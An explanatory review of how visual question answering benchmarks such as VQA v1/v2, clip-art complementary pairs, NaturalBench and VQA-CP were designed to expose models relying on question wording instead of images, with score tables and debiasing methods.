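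Kafle and Kanan more accurately report the comparison between the two inputs, and they add that a question's phrasing strongly biases the answer. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* shares all three of the 2016 paper's authors and cites that paper among studies showing that models follow "superficial correlations in the training data" and make too little use of the image.

The 2019 summary also gets the history partly wrong. It presents the 2016 findings as the motive for three efforts to reduce bias in VQA datasets, but only one of them came later. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example of snow-covered ground to explain why a correct answer may not reflect any understanding of the scene. The other two, Zhang and colleagues' work on clip-art scenes and a visual Turing test by Donald Geman and colleagues, are from 2015, and Agrawal, Batra and Parikh cite both. Researchers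 were therefore already trying to control the bias by restricting questions to yes or no before the 2016 paper appeared.

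## Does restricting questions to yes or no remove the bias?

A yes/no question names everything the system has to look for. To answer "What is the man playing?", a system must come up with the word "tennis", but "Is the man playing tennis?" supplies the word, so the system only has to check whether the picture matches. Zhang and colleagues call this visual verification, and they chose yes/no questions partly for this reason and partly because the answers are easier to score. Scoring by exact match does little harm when there are only two answers. According to Agrawal and colleagues, people who saw VQA v1's clip-art scenes scored 95.96% on the yes/no questions and 75.33% on the "other" questions. If yes and no were equally likely for every question, guessing would score 50% on average, and any higher accuracy would have to come from the picture.

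Always answering "yes" scores 68.67% on Zhang and colleagues' clip-art questions. Their question-only network reached 78.90%, and giving a similar network a description of the whole scene lowered the score slightly, to 78.49%. Their best model, which focuses on the objects named in the question, reached 79.20%, only 0.3 points more than the question-only network.

The image also added only about two points to the 2015 two-layer model's score on yes/no questions about photographs, compared with 13 points on "other" questions. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Liu and van den Hengel, 2016) lists similar figures for the full clip-art dataset. Adding the scene raised an LSTM model's score from 76.88% to 77.45% on yes/no questions and from 38.79% to 56.41% on "other" questions. Restricting a test to yes/no questions therefore kept the questions on which the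 picture helped these models least. The scenes did contain the answers, since people who saw them got nearly all the questions right.

### Why guessing scores more than 50%

"Yes" has an advantage partly because people give that answer more often than "no". It makes up 58.83% of the individual answers to yes/no questions about photographs and 55.86% of those about clip-art. But always answering "yes" scores 70.81% on the photograph questions, 12 points more than its share of the answers.

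The difference comes from partial credit, which can give both "yes" and "no" full marks when people are split. If all ten people agree, one answer scores 1 and the other 0, so the inflation comes only from questions on which people disagree.

So 50% is the wrong baseline for a yes/no test scored this way. Even if "yes" and "no" were the majority answer equally often, a program that always gave the same answer would score more than 50% as long as people disagreed on some questions.

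### Choosing questions whose answers are hard to predict

*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman et al., 2015) kept the yes/no format but used a program, the query engine, to control which questions a system receives. The images were urban street scenes in which people had marked the objects and labelled their attributes and relationships. Agrawal and colleagues counted 2,591 images in the dataset.

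The engine generates four kinds of question. The first two are whether a region of the picture contains an object with certain attributes, and whether it contains exactly one such object. A "yes" to the second question singles out that object, and the engine can then generate the other two kinds, which are about the object's attributes and its relationships to other objects. In an example from Brown University (2015), the first question is whether there is a person in a region, the next is whether there is anything else there, and a later one is "Are person1 and person2 talking?"

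Each round of the test works as follows:

1. The engine lists the questions that make sense at that point. It cannot ask whether a person is carrying something until it has singled out the person.
2. For each question, it estimates the probability that the answer is "yes", given all the earlier questions and their correct answers.
3. It keeps the questions for which this probability is close to one half and picks among them, with a preference for simple questions and for those that continue the current line of inquiry.
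4. A human operator gives the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. For example, the operator would reject a question about whether someone is carrying something if most of that person's body is hidden. The engine then proposes another question.
5. The system under test answers the question. It then receives the correct answer and the next question.

If H is the history of questions and correct answers, the engine's rule is to ask a question only if

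|P(yes | H) − 1/2| ≤ ε

for some small ε. A system that knows the whole history but cannot see the picture does best by always choosing the more probable answer. It is then right with probability of at most 1/2 + ε. If ε were 0.1, for example, it could expect to score no more than 60%.

This condition is stricter than making "yes" and "no" equally common for each question, because it also covers what the earlier answers reveal. In the later paper *Information Pursuit* (2017), Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues, including Donald Geman, note for example that there is no point in asking "Is it an urban scene?" once the answer to "Is there a skyscraper?" is "yes". Their system analyses pictures rather than testing other systems, but a simplified version of its rule for choosing questions is very similar to this condition. It picks the question whose answer has the highest entropy given the evidence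 so far, and the entropy of a yes/no answer is highest, at 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the engine estimates probabilities. The direct way to estimate the probability of a "yes" is to find the annotated images that match the whole history of questions and answers, then count how often the answer to the new question is "yes" among them. But the answer to each unpredictable question rules out about half of the remaining images. Even if all 2,591 images were available, about 81 would be left after five answers and 40 after six, and the engine requires at least 80. In The Brown Daily Herald's *brothers explore future of visual turing tests* (2015), Donald Geman explained that as the questions add up, very few examples are left for estimating the answer to the next one.

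The engine avoids this problem by ignoring parts of the history it treats as irrelevant. When it estimates whether another object is present, for instance, it drops the earlier answers about attributes and relationships. This could leave some answers partly predictable from earlier ones. If people crossing a street tend to appear near stopped cars, an answer confirming that a person is crossing makes a later "yes" about a car more likely, but the engine's estimate would not reflect this. Geman and colleagues call the answers "essentially unpredictable", which seems fair if such connections are weak.

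The method also has significant drawbacks. Someone has to check every question against every test picture, and the vocabulary is fixed. The system receives questions in a form that needs no language processing, so the test is "only about vision", whereas VQA v1 tests whether a system can handle whatever a person might type. James Hays, a computer scientist at Brown who was not involved in the work, told the Herald that the most immediate question was how well vision systems would do on the test.

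### Changing the picture so that the answer flips

Zhang and colleagues kept the crowd workers' questions and changed the pictures. They started with VQA v1's 36,717 yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, for which the correct answers were public. A worker saw a scene, a question and its current answer, and had to edit the scene so that the answer changed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", the worker could drag the sun into a clear part of the sky. The result is a complementary pair, two similar images for which the same question has different answers.

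Workers were supposed to make the smallest edit that would change the answer. They were to try a new expression or pose first, then move objects, and add or remove objects only if nothing else worked. The question also had to remain valid, so a worker who wanted the answer "no" to "Is the woman sitting on a couch?" could make her stand up but could not delete her. Without this rule, a missing woman could have become an easy sign that the answer was "no".

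Zhang and colleagues gave workers 11,760 training scenes and 6,000 test scenes, about half of those available. The workers produced 10,295 new scenes for training and 5,328 for testing. Together with the originals, these make a balanced training set of 22,055 examples and a balanced test set of 11,328, similar in size to the unbalanced sets. Ten people then answered the question for each new test scene.

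The comparison used three networks. One receives only the question. Another also receives a summary of the whole scene, including its objects and the poses and expressions of the people. The third reduces the question to a main object, a relation and a second object, so that "Is there a cat in the room?" becomes "cat, in, room". It then finds the clip-art pieces that best match the two objects and uses detailed information about them and their relative positions. None of the networks needs to recognise anything from pixels, because the clip-art files already list what is in each scene and where.

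All scores below are percentages under VQA's partial-credit scoring. The fixed answer is "yes" on the unbalanced test and "no" on the balanced one.

| Model | Unbalanced test, unbalanced training | Unbalanced test, balanced training | Balanced test, unbalanced training | Balanced test, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 68.67 | 68.67 | 63.85 | 63.85 |
| Question only | 78.90 | 60.80 | 65.98 | 63.33 |
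| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 69.19 | 65.89 | 71.03 |
| Question and selected objects | 79.20 | 72.80 | 68.08 | 74.65 |

Balancing removed most of the advantage a model could gain from the question's wording alone. The question-only network trained on unbalanced data fell from 78.90% to 65.98% on the balanced test, about two points above always giving the same answer. The same architecture trained on balanced data did no better than that fixed answer. The two points may come from questions whose answers workers could not flip, such as "Is it raining?", where the answer was still always "no". If so, the network trained on balanced data did not exploit those questions.

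The networks with access to the scene had also learned to rely on the wording. After training on the unbalanced set, they scored 65.89% and 68.08% on the balanced test, little or no better than the question-only network. Training on the balanced set instead raised these scores by 5.1 and 6.6 points. More data cannot explain the gain, because the balanced training set was slightly smaller than the unbalanced one (19,853 examples compared with 21,957) after Zhang and colleagues set some examples aside for validation. Some of the gain could come from training on scenes that resemble those in the test, though the question-only network did not benefit in the same way.

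Balanced training lowered every network's score on the unbalanced test. The best network's score fell from 79.20% to 72.80% because it could no longer rely on the original questioners' habits. Someone using only the unbalanced test would have concluded that balanced training made the networks worse.

### Scoring both scenes of a pair

Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both scenes. A question-only model scores 0, because it must give the same answer to both. After training on unbalanced data, the network with the whole-scene summary got 3.20% of pairs right and the one that selects objects got 9.84%. Training on balanced data raised these scores to 23.13% and 34.73%.

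These pairs exclude questions on which the majority of the ten people disagreed with the answer that the worker had intended, and there is no partial credit. The pair score therefore also limits how accurate a model can be on the individual scenes. If it gets both scenes right in a fraction b of the pairs and exactly one right in a fraction s, then

accuracy on single scenes = b + s/2 ≤ (1 + b)/2

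because b + s cannot exceed 1. For the best model, b is 0.3473, so it answered at most 67.4% of the individual scenes in these pairs correctly. Its published score of 74.65% on the whole balanced test is more flattering, at least partly because of partial credit.

Question-only models score 0 on pairs, but a model can score above 0 without understanding. Tossing a coin separately for each scene would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, more than the 23.13% of the network with the whole-scene summary. That network was probably not guessing at random, since it scored well above the fixed answer on single scenes. It more likely gave the same answer to both scenes too often. The pair score exposes this fault well, but it is best read alongside ordinary accuracy.

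Teney and colleagues considered the pair score more meaningful than the score on single scenes. Their model represents the scene as a network of objects and the question as a network of words, and matches words to objects. It got 39.1% of pairs right, over four points more than Zhang and colleagues' best model, although the two models scored almost the same on single scenes (74.94% and 74.65%). Teney and colleagues still considered 39% low, and doubted that a model could learn all the necessary concepts from questions and answers alone.

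### How far the balancing went

Balancing reduced the share of test questions without a complementary scene from 92.65% to 20.48%. For 5.93% of the balanced test set, workers could not flip the answer with the clip-art they had. For the other 14.55%, most of the ten people did not give the answer the worker had intended, either because the edit failed or because people disagreed about what the scene showed.

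The 5.93% understates how often the editing failed. It is 672 failures out of 11,328 scenes, a total that includes the new scenes the workers made. They attempted only 6,000 edits, so they failed on 11.2% of them. On the training scenes, they failed on 12.5%. These failures also matter more than their number suggests, because some involve questions that always have the same answer, which are the easiest to guess.

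Editing could also introduce a new hint. "Yes" was the more common answer in the original scenes, so edits more often changed a "yes" to a "no" than the reverse. If edited scenes look slightly different, perhaps because objects are in odd places, a model could learn to answer "no" whenever it detects an edit. Answering "yes" to every original scene and "no" to every edited one would probably get more than half of the pairs right. The models scored well below that, so they cannot have done this consistently. Testing a model on the scene without the question would check this more directly, but Zhang and colleagues' baselines do not include such a model.

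### What yes/no questions and clip-art leave out

Only 40.66% of VQA v1's clip-art questions have yes/no answers, and the share for photographs is similar. A test limited to yes/no questions excludes those that ask a system to count or name something. A counting question can be rephrased as a yes/no question, such as "Are there three dogs?", but the system is then given a number to check, and a guess has a good chance of being right.

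A yes/no test can miss large differences between systems. On the full clip-art dataset, Teney and colleagues compared their model with an earlier combination of several models from the University of Tokyo. The two scored almost the same on yes/no questions, at 81.26% and 80.70%. But Teney and colleagues' model scored 76.47% on number questions, compared with 58.82% for the Tokyo system, and was almost six points behind on the "other" questions.

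The method also depended on clip-art. A worker could move the sun with a mouse, but Zhang and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to produce a matching version of a real photograph. For photographs, they suggested asking workers to find a different picture in which the same question has another answer. They expected the two photographs to differ more than two versions of a clip-art scene do, which would make the right answer easier to identify, although the objects would be harder to recognise. Editing pictures has since become much easier, as the four-eared rabbit in *CounterCount* illustrates.

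## Does pairing each question with two photographs remove the bias?

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 using the approach that Zhang and colleagues had suggested for photographs. They searched COCO for a second picture for which the same question had a different answer, and did this for every kind of question, not only yes/no questions.

### How workers found the second photograph

For each question in VQA v1, the search had three steps:

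1. A program found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. To measure similarity, it compared the lists of 4,096 numbers that VGGNet produces, which the standard model of 2015 also used as its image summaries.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Anything the question assumed had to be true of the new picture, so "What is the woman doing?" required a visible woman. If none of the 24 was suitable, the worker selected "not possible".
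3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

Workers picked a second photograph for about 479,000 of the 614,000 questions. Goyal and colleagues also added about 18,000 test examples to help detect anomalous results. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA v1, and uses the same collection of about 200,000 photographs.

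The answers became more varied, with entropy within each question type rising by 56% on average. "Yes" and "no" became more evenly matched after openings such as "is there", and "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis" in questions that begin "what sport". But entropy can rise without making the answers harder to guess, so a question-only model gives a more direct test of the balancing.

### Separating the effect of balance from the effect of more data

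Goyal and colleagues tested a question-only model and the three models that Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had studied. VQA v2 is larger than VQA v1, so Goyal and colleagues also made a balanced training set about the size of v1's. All scores are percentages on validation questions.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half-size v2, tested on v2 | Trained on full v2, tested on v2 |
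|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| Co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |

The first two columns of scores differ only in the test. The question-only model lost 6.8 points because the answer patterns it had learned from VQA v1 were less often correct on the balanced test. The other models lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points. CNN+LSTM led the question-only model by 6.2 points on both tests, so its loss is about what one would expect if it had lost only points it got from the wording. The new photographs may also have been harder to tell apart, since VGGNet's own summaries determined which ones the workers saw. That should have reduced CNN+LSTM's lead, but a balanced test also has more questions where the picture can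 help, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The three models that use images scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher when trained on a balanced set of similar size instead of the old one. The question-only model gained only 0.07 points, so the improvement depended on the images.

Doubling the balanced training set then added another 2.4 to 3.1 points for the models that use images. MCB recovered 4.9 of the 6.1 points it had lost, 1.9 from balancing and 3.1 from the extra data. Comparing only 54.22% with 59.14% would therefore overestimate the benefit of balancing by a factor of more than two. The question-only model also gained 1.5 points from the extra data, so the wording of VQA v2's questions still helped predict the answers.

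Balanced training mainly helped with yes/no questions. MCB's score on them fell from 81.20% to 70.40% when the test changed, then rose to 74.89% with balanced training and 77.37% with the full set. On the "other" questions, balanced training lowered its score slightly, from 47.90% to 47.43%, and the score rose to 51.23% only with the additional data.

VQA v2 also separated good models from weaker ones more clearly. On VQA v1's yes/no questions, MCB led the co-attention model by only 1.2 points, and just 0.15 points separated the top four entries in the 2016 challenge. When Goyal and colleagues trained and tested both models on VQA v2, MCB's lead grew to 5.6 points. MCB used a stronger image network, so the models probably differed in how well they recognized what was in an image, and the yes/no scores on VQA v1 mostly didn't reflect this difference.

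Scores on complementary pairs were much lower. The co-attention model answered correctly for both photographs in 13.5% of pairs after training on VQA v1 and in 17.7% after training on balanced data. The share of pairs for which it gave the same answer twice fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, but when its answers differed, they were hardly more likely to both be right. Both were correct in at most 34% of those pairs after training on VQA v1 and at most 35% after training on balanced data.

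Another experiment suggests that models had difficulty distinguishing the paired photographs. Goyal and colleagues ranked the 24 similar photographs by the probability a VQA model gave the original answer for each, lowest first. The photograph that the worker had chosen was among the top five 21.65% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. The test is harsh because several of the 24 might have been suitable and the worker chose only one.

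### Why the wording still helps

The question-only model scored 44.26% on the test-standard split of VQA v2. It reached 67.01% on yes/no questions, about six points more than always answering "yes".

Some of the remaining bias comes from questions that have no second photograph. Workers selected "not possible" for 22% of VQA v1's questions, often because the object the question asked about was small and did not appear in the similar photographs, or because a different answer would have been rare. The most predictable questions were therefore among the hardest to balance. Workers had trouble finding a banana that was not yellow, for example, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that COCO contains any picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes".

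In about 9% of cases, the most common answer from the ten new workers matched the original answer, either because they disagreed with the worker who picked the photograph or because that worker made a mistake. If this figure refers to the 479,000 questions with a second photograph, about 20% of the examples in VQA v2 are not in a pair with two different answers, almost the same as the 20.48% in Zhang and colleagues' balanced clip-art test.

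Pairing also leaves rare answers rare, because it gives a question two answers without making every possible answer equally common. If the original answer to a "How many" question is 3, the second photograph may well show 2, which was already the most common count. This may explain why balancing affected yes/no questions the most. The two-layer question-only model scored 78.41% on yes/no questions in VQA v1, about 11 points higher than in VQA v2, but only about three points higher on number and "other" questions. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from different parts of the test sets.

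### What perfect pairing would guarantee

Suppose that every question had two photographs with different answers. A question-only model gives the same answer for both, so it can be right for at most one of them, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. For a given question, its best possible score is

best accuracy = ½ × (share of the question's pairs that contain the most widely shared answer)

With yes/no questions, every pair contains both answers, so always answering "yes" scores exactly 50%. With "How many dogs are there?", always answering "2" would also score 50% if every pair included a photo of two dogs. If only 60% of the pairs did, and no other number of dogs appeared in more of them, the best score from always giving the same answer would be 30%.

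VQA v2 falls short of this guarantee. If 20% of its examples are outside a genuine pair, the limit on question-only accuracy is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60%, and partial credit can push it higher. The trained question-only model scored 43%, well below that limit, so the pairing alone did not force its score that low.

Zhang and colleagues' stricter pair score lowers the limit for genuine pairs from 50% to zero. Haocun Ye, Xinlong Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same Reward, Different Skills* for any model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer, if no answer is acceptable for both pictures. The proof does not cover random guessing.

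As with the edited clip-art, a model could still earn points for a pair by detecting which picture was added. Asking a second question with the answers reversed prevents this.

### Two photographs and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) introduces a test for vision-language models in which each item has two photographs and two questions. The answer to one question is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the answers to the other question are reversed. A model that gives each question the same answer for both photographs, or each photograph the same answer for both questions, gets only two of the four combinations right. Some items use two-option multiple-choice questions arranged the same way.

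NaturalBench used existing models to automate much of the work that had made VQA v2 laborious. It drew on collections of captioned photographs, selecting pairs in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had matched one picture with the other's caption. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions that would distinguish the pictures. Two people answered each question, with "unanswerable" as an option, and the question was kept only if both answered correctly. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, and another 2,400 are in Chinese and Hindi.

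To check for hints in the text, the makers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, then tested it on the other half. It did no better than chance. On six earlier benchmarks, GPT-3.5 had scored well above chance after the same procedure, and sometimes as high as a model trained with the images.

These are some of the scores in the paper's 2025 version, in percent:

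| | Single answers | Both photographs for a question | Both questions for a photograph | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The gap between models and people looks much wider in the last column than in the first, partly because getting all four answers right is harder than getting one right. If a model's errors were independent, its score for all four would be its single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power. That gives 55.0% for o3, almost exactly its actual score, so o3's 37-point gap to people is not by itself evidence that it ignores the pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, the same calculation gives 22.5%, well above its actual 14.8%.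 Its errors are spread across more groups than independent errors would be, as one would expect if it often repeats an answer when the picture changes.

*NaturalBench* tested this explanation by adjusting each model's threshold for choosing an answer, so that it had to give different answers for the two photographs. GPT-4o then got both answers right for 94.0% of questions, up from 65.0%, and LLaVA-1.5 for 86.2%, up from 38.6%. The models usually matched "yes" to the right picture when forced to choose, but otherwise leaned too strongly towards one answer. The adjusted task is also easier, because guessing gets both right 50% of the time when the answers must differ, compared with 25% otherwise.

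Scores also depend on whether the question comes before or after the image. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* that a smaller LLaVA-1.5 model answered "yes" to everything when the question came first. It scored 50.0% on POPE, an ordinary yes/no test, and 0% on NaturalBench's groups of four. With the image first, it scored 87.1% and 12.3%. Putting the question after the image also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's group score from 27.0% to 35.1%, so a difference of a few points between papers may come from the prompt rather than the model.

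In November 2026, *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues) reported NaturalBench scores for four open models that write out their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 38.7%, Kimi-VL 36.4%, Qwen3-VL-8B 34.4% and GLM-4.1V 28.0%. These scores presumably require all four answers in a group to be right, since guessing would get half of the individual answers right. The models are fairly small, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

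Ma and colleagues also show that a model can fail such a test for reasons unrelated to the wording. Across NaturalBench and three other benchmarks, 42% of the reasoning traces contained contradictory descriptions of the same detail in a picture, such as a sign that pointed left and later right. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 29.1% when its reasoning contained such a contradiction and 44.0% when it did not. Harder pictures may cause both the contradictions and the errors, but a model that misreads a sign is still using the picture as well as the question.

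### Edited photographs and paired videos

Image-editing software can now alter photographs the way Zhang and colleagues' workers altered clip-art. For *BLINK-Twice*, Junyan Ye, Dongzhi Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 345 photographs that are easy to misread, such as one of a dog that hides a man's face and seems to be his head. They used GPT-4o to edit some of them so that the answer to a question changed, and 103 edited pictures passed a manual check. The scoring again requires four correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 26.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 19.8%.

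Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, scored 3.5%, below the 6.25% expected from random guessing. It was right on 68.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 13.4% of those whose answer was "yes". A strong tendency to give one answer can push a group score below chance even when the model is given the picture. The test has only about a hundred edited pictures, so small differences between models mean little.

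Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, give each question three generated pictures, each with a different answer. The text alone strongly suggests one answer and makes the other two seem unlikely. A question-only model that always chose the suggested answer would be right for a third of the pictures, compared with half in a two-picture design. GPT-4o scored 66.17% and people scored about 98%.

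The same method works for video. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of 55,000 questions about physical events. Each question comes with two nearly identical videos that have different answers, and a model must get both right. The best model scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing. In each of the 350 pairs in *TwinPast* (2026), both videos end with at least five seconds of identical footage. A model that uses only the last few frames cannot tell them apart, so the pairs test whether a model uses what happened earlier.

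Paired tests can also show that a model's vision is getting worse while its benchmark scores improve. Haocun Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding it for correct answers. In two long runs, its accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. They also tested whether it could give the coordinates of a named point in pairs of plots, with the point in a different place in each plot. The share of pairs for which it got both answers right fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%.

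## What happens to a model when the usual answer is wrong?

VQA v2's pairs weaken the language prior, but the usual answers are still the same in training and in the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues redistributed the existing questions so that the usual answer in training is usually wrong in the test. They called the new dataset VQA-CP (for "changing priors") and built one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2.

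### How VQA-CP changes the usual answers

Agrawal and colleagues started by merging the training and validation questions, because the answers to the original test questions are not public. They then divided them as follows:

1. They grouped questions that have the same question type and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into a different group.
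2. They put one group in the test set and noted which words in its question type and answer were still missing from the training set.
3. They put in the training set whichever remaining group supplied the most missing words.
4. They repeated this until the test set held about a third of the data, then put all the remaining groups in training.

The procedure never splits a group, so no combination of question type and answer should appear in both the training and test sets. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The two sets still share most of their vocabulary. In the second version, the training questions contain 99% of the words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the", and the 1,000 most common training answers cover almost 96% of the test answers.

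Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several models on both the original and the new divisions. These included SAN (stacked attention networks), which weights regions of the picture in two rounds, and NMN (neural module networks), which assembles a network from small parts to suit each question. All scores are percentages.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
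| Commonest answer per question type | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| NMN | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The first strategy would score zero on VQA-CP if the ten people who answered each question always agreed. CNN+LSTM lost more than 30 points on each version, and even MCB lost more than 23. SAN scored higher than NMN on the original data but lower on VQA-CP.

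Accuracy fell most on yes/no questions. Between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, MCB dropped from 77.91% to 41.01% on these, which is worse than random guessing, and from 51.76% to 40.57% on the "other" questions. Pretraining on large collections of images and text helped less than one might expect. In *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022) found that the pretrained model LXMERT fell from 73.06% on VQA v2 to 51.78% on VQA-CP v2. It lost about 42 points on yes/no questions but less than five on the "other" questions.

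Part of any such drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since even a model that weights the prior correctly will do worse when the prior reverses. But the mistakes models make on ordinary tests also reflect the training data. In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), the wrong answers to VQA v1's "how many" questions were mostly 2, 1 and 3, which are also the most common correct answers in training.

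Agrawal and colleagues' remedy was GVQA, a model built on SAN. It removes the question type from the question before selecting which regions of the image to use, so the part that examines a picture of a dog has no information about whether the question is about colour or breed. A separate part uses the whole question to predict which kind of answer is plausible. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, about six points above SAN, but scored about four points below SAN on VQA v2.

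### Training against a question-only model

Most later methods kept an existing model and changed its training. They added a question-only branch, a small network that learns the language prior, and used it to push the full model to learn what the branch could not.

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) trains a question-only branch and the full model as adversaries. The branch learns to answer from the full model's encoding of the question alone. Training adjusts that encoding to make the branch fail, while still requiring the full model to answer correctly. If the pressure is too strong, the encoding loses even the information that "What color" calls for a colour. A second term rewards the full model for being more certain than the branch, because the picture should narrow down the answer.

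Together the two terms raised SAN from 24.96% to 33.29% on VQA-CP v2. UpDown, a stronger model that attends to objects found by a detector, improved much less, from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its score rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell by more than 10 on "other" questions. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, give examples of errors this kind of training can cause. One model answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal, and another had trouble with a question that depended on knowing that mustard is yellow.

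Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the branch to change how much the model learns from each example. For every possible answer, the branch produces a number between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the model's score for that answer by this number:

loss = −log softmax( f(v, q) ⊙ σ(b(q)) )[a] + question-only loss

Here f(v, q) is the model's list of scores for image v and question q, and b(q) is the branch's list. The function σ maps each of the branch's scores to a value between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element, and [a] selects the probability of the correct answer. The last term trains the branch to answer from the question.

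Cadene and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the colour of a banana, for which the question-only branch favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the multiplication raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.94. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from an example it could have answered from the question alone. If the banana is green, the multiplication lowers the probability of "green", and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. After training, Cadene and colleagues discard the branch and use the full model alone. Its accuracy rose from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2 and fell by about two points on VQA v2.

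*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduces a similar method called learned mixing. A simple model first learns the prior from the question type alone. The full model then trains in an ensemble with it, where the probability of each answer is proportional to p × b^g, with p coming from the full model and b from the simple one. The exponent g varies by example, so the full model can learn how much to rely on the prior each time. With g fixed at 1, UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.18% to 39.93%. Learning g raised it to 48.69%. The full model can still learn the prior itself by setting g to zero, and adding a penalty to discourage this raised accuracy to 52.05%.

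All these methods have a drawback, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge. If the prior already gives the right answer, the full model gets little training signal to learn another way of reaching it, so training effectively uses less data. *Loss re-scaling VQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2020) gives more weight in training to answers that are rare for their question type, without using a branch.

### High scores from reversing the prior

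Much of the improvement on VQA-CP was on yes/no questions, where cheating is easy. If the usual answer is probably wrong and there are only two answers, the other one is probably right.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, built some deliberately useless methods to show how far this goes. One counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, then answers test questions at random, choosing rare answers more often than common ones, in inverse proportion to their counts. It uses only the first few words of the question and ignores the picture. Another uses a trained UpDown model but never gives the model's top-ranked answer.

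A third method, closer to the published ones, also shows the model each training question with a random picture and penalises it for favouring the correct answer. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column below gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from VQA-CP's training set, whose usual answers are the same as in training.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out questions |
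|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Adversarial training | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | not given |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | not given |
| Learned mixing with penalty | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | not given |
| Random answers, reversed frequencies | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| UpDown without its first choice | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
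| Random pictures, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 |
| Random pictures, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

The random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Raising λ from 5 to 12 improved the overall VQA-CP score by four points but lowered accuracy on both the "other" questions and the held-out questions, so the higher score doesn't mean the model is better.

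Two common practices had hidden this. Researchers usually checked for side effects by retraining a method on VQA v2, where the paired photographs leave less of a prior to reverse. With λ at 12, the random-picture method lost less than three points on that check, compared with more than ten on the held-out questions. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test scores, which favors any setting that reverses the prior, even if nobody intended it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had explained that a proper validation set is hard to make because its usual answers would have to differ from those in both training and test, and yes/no questions have no third option.

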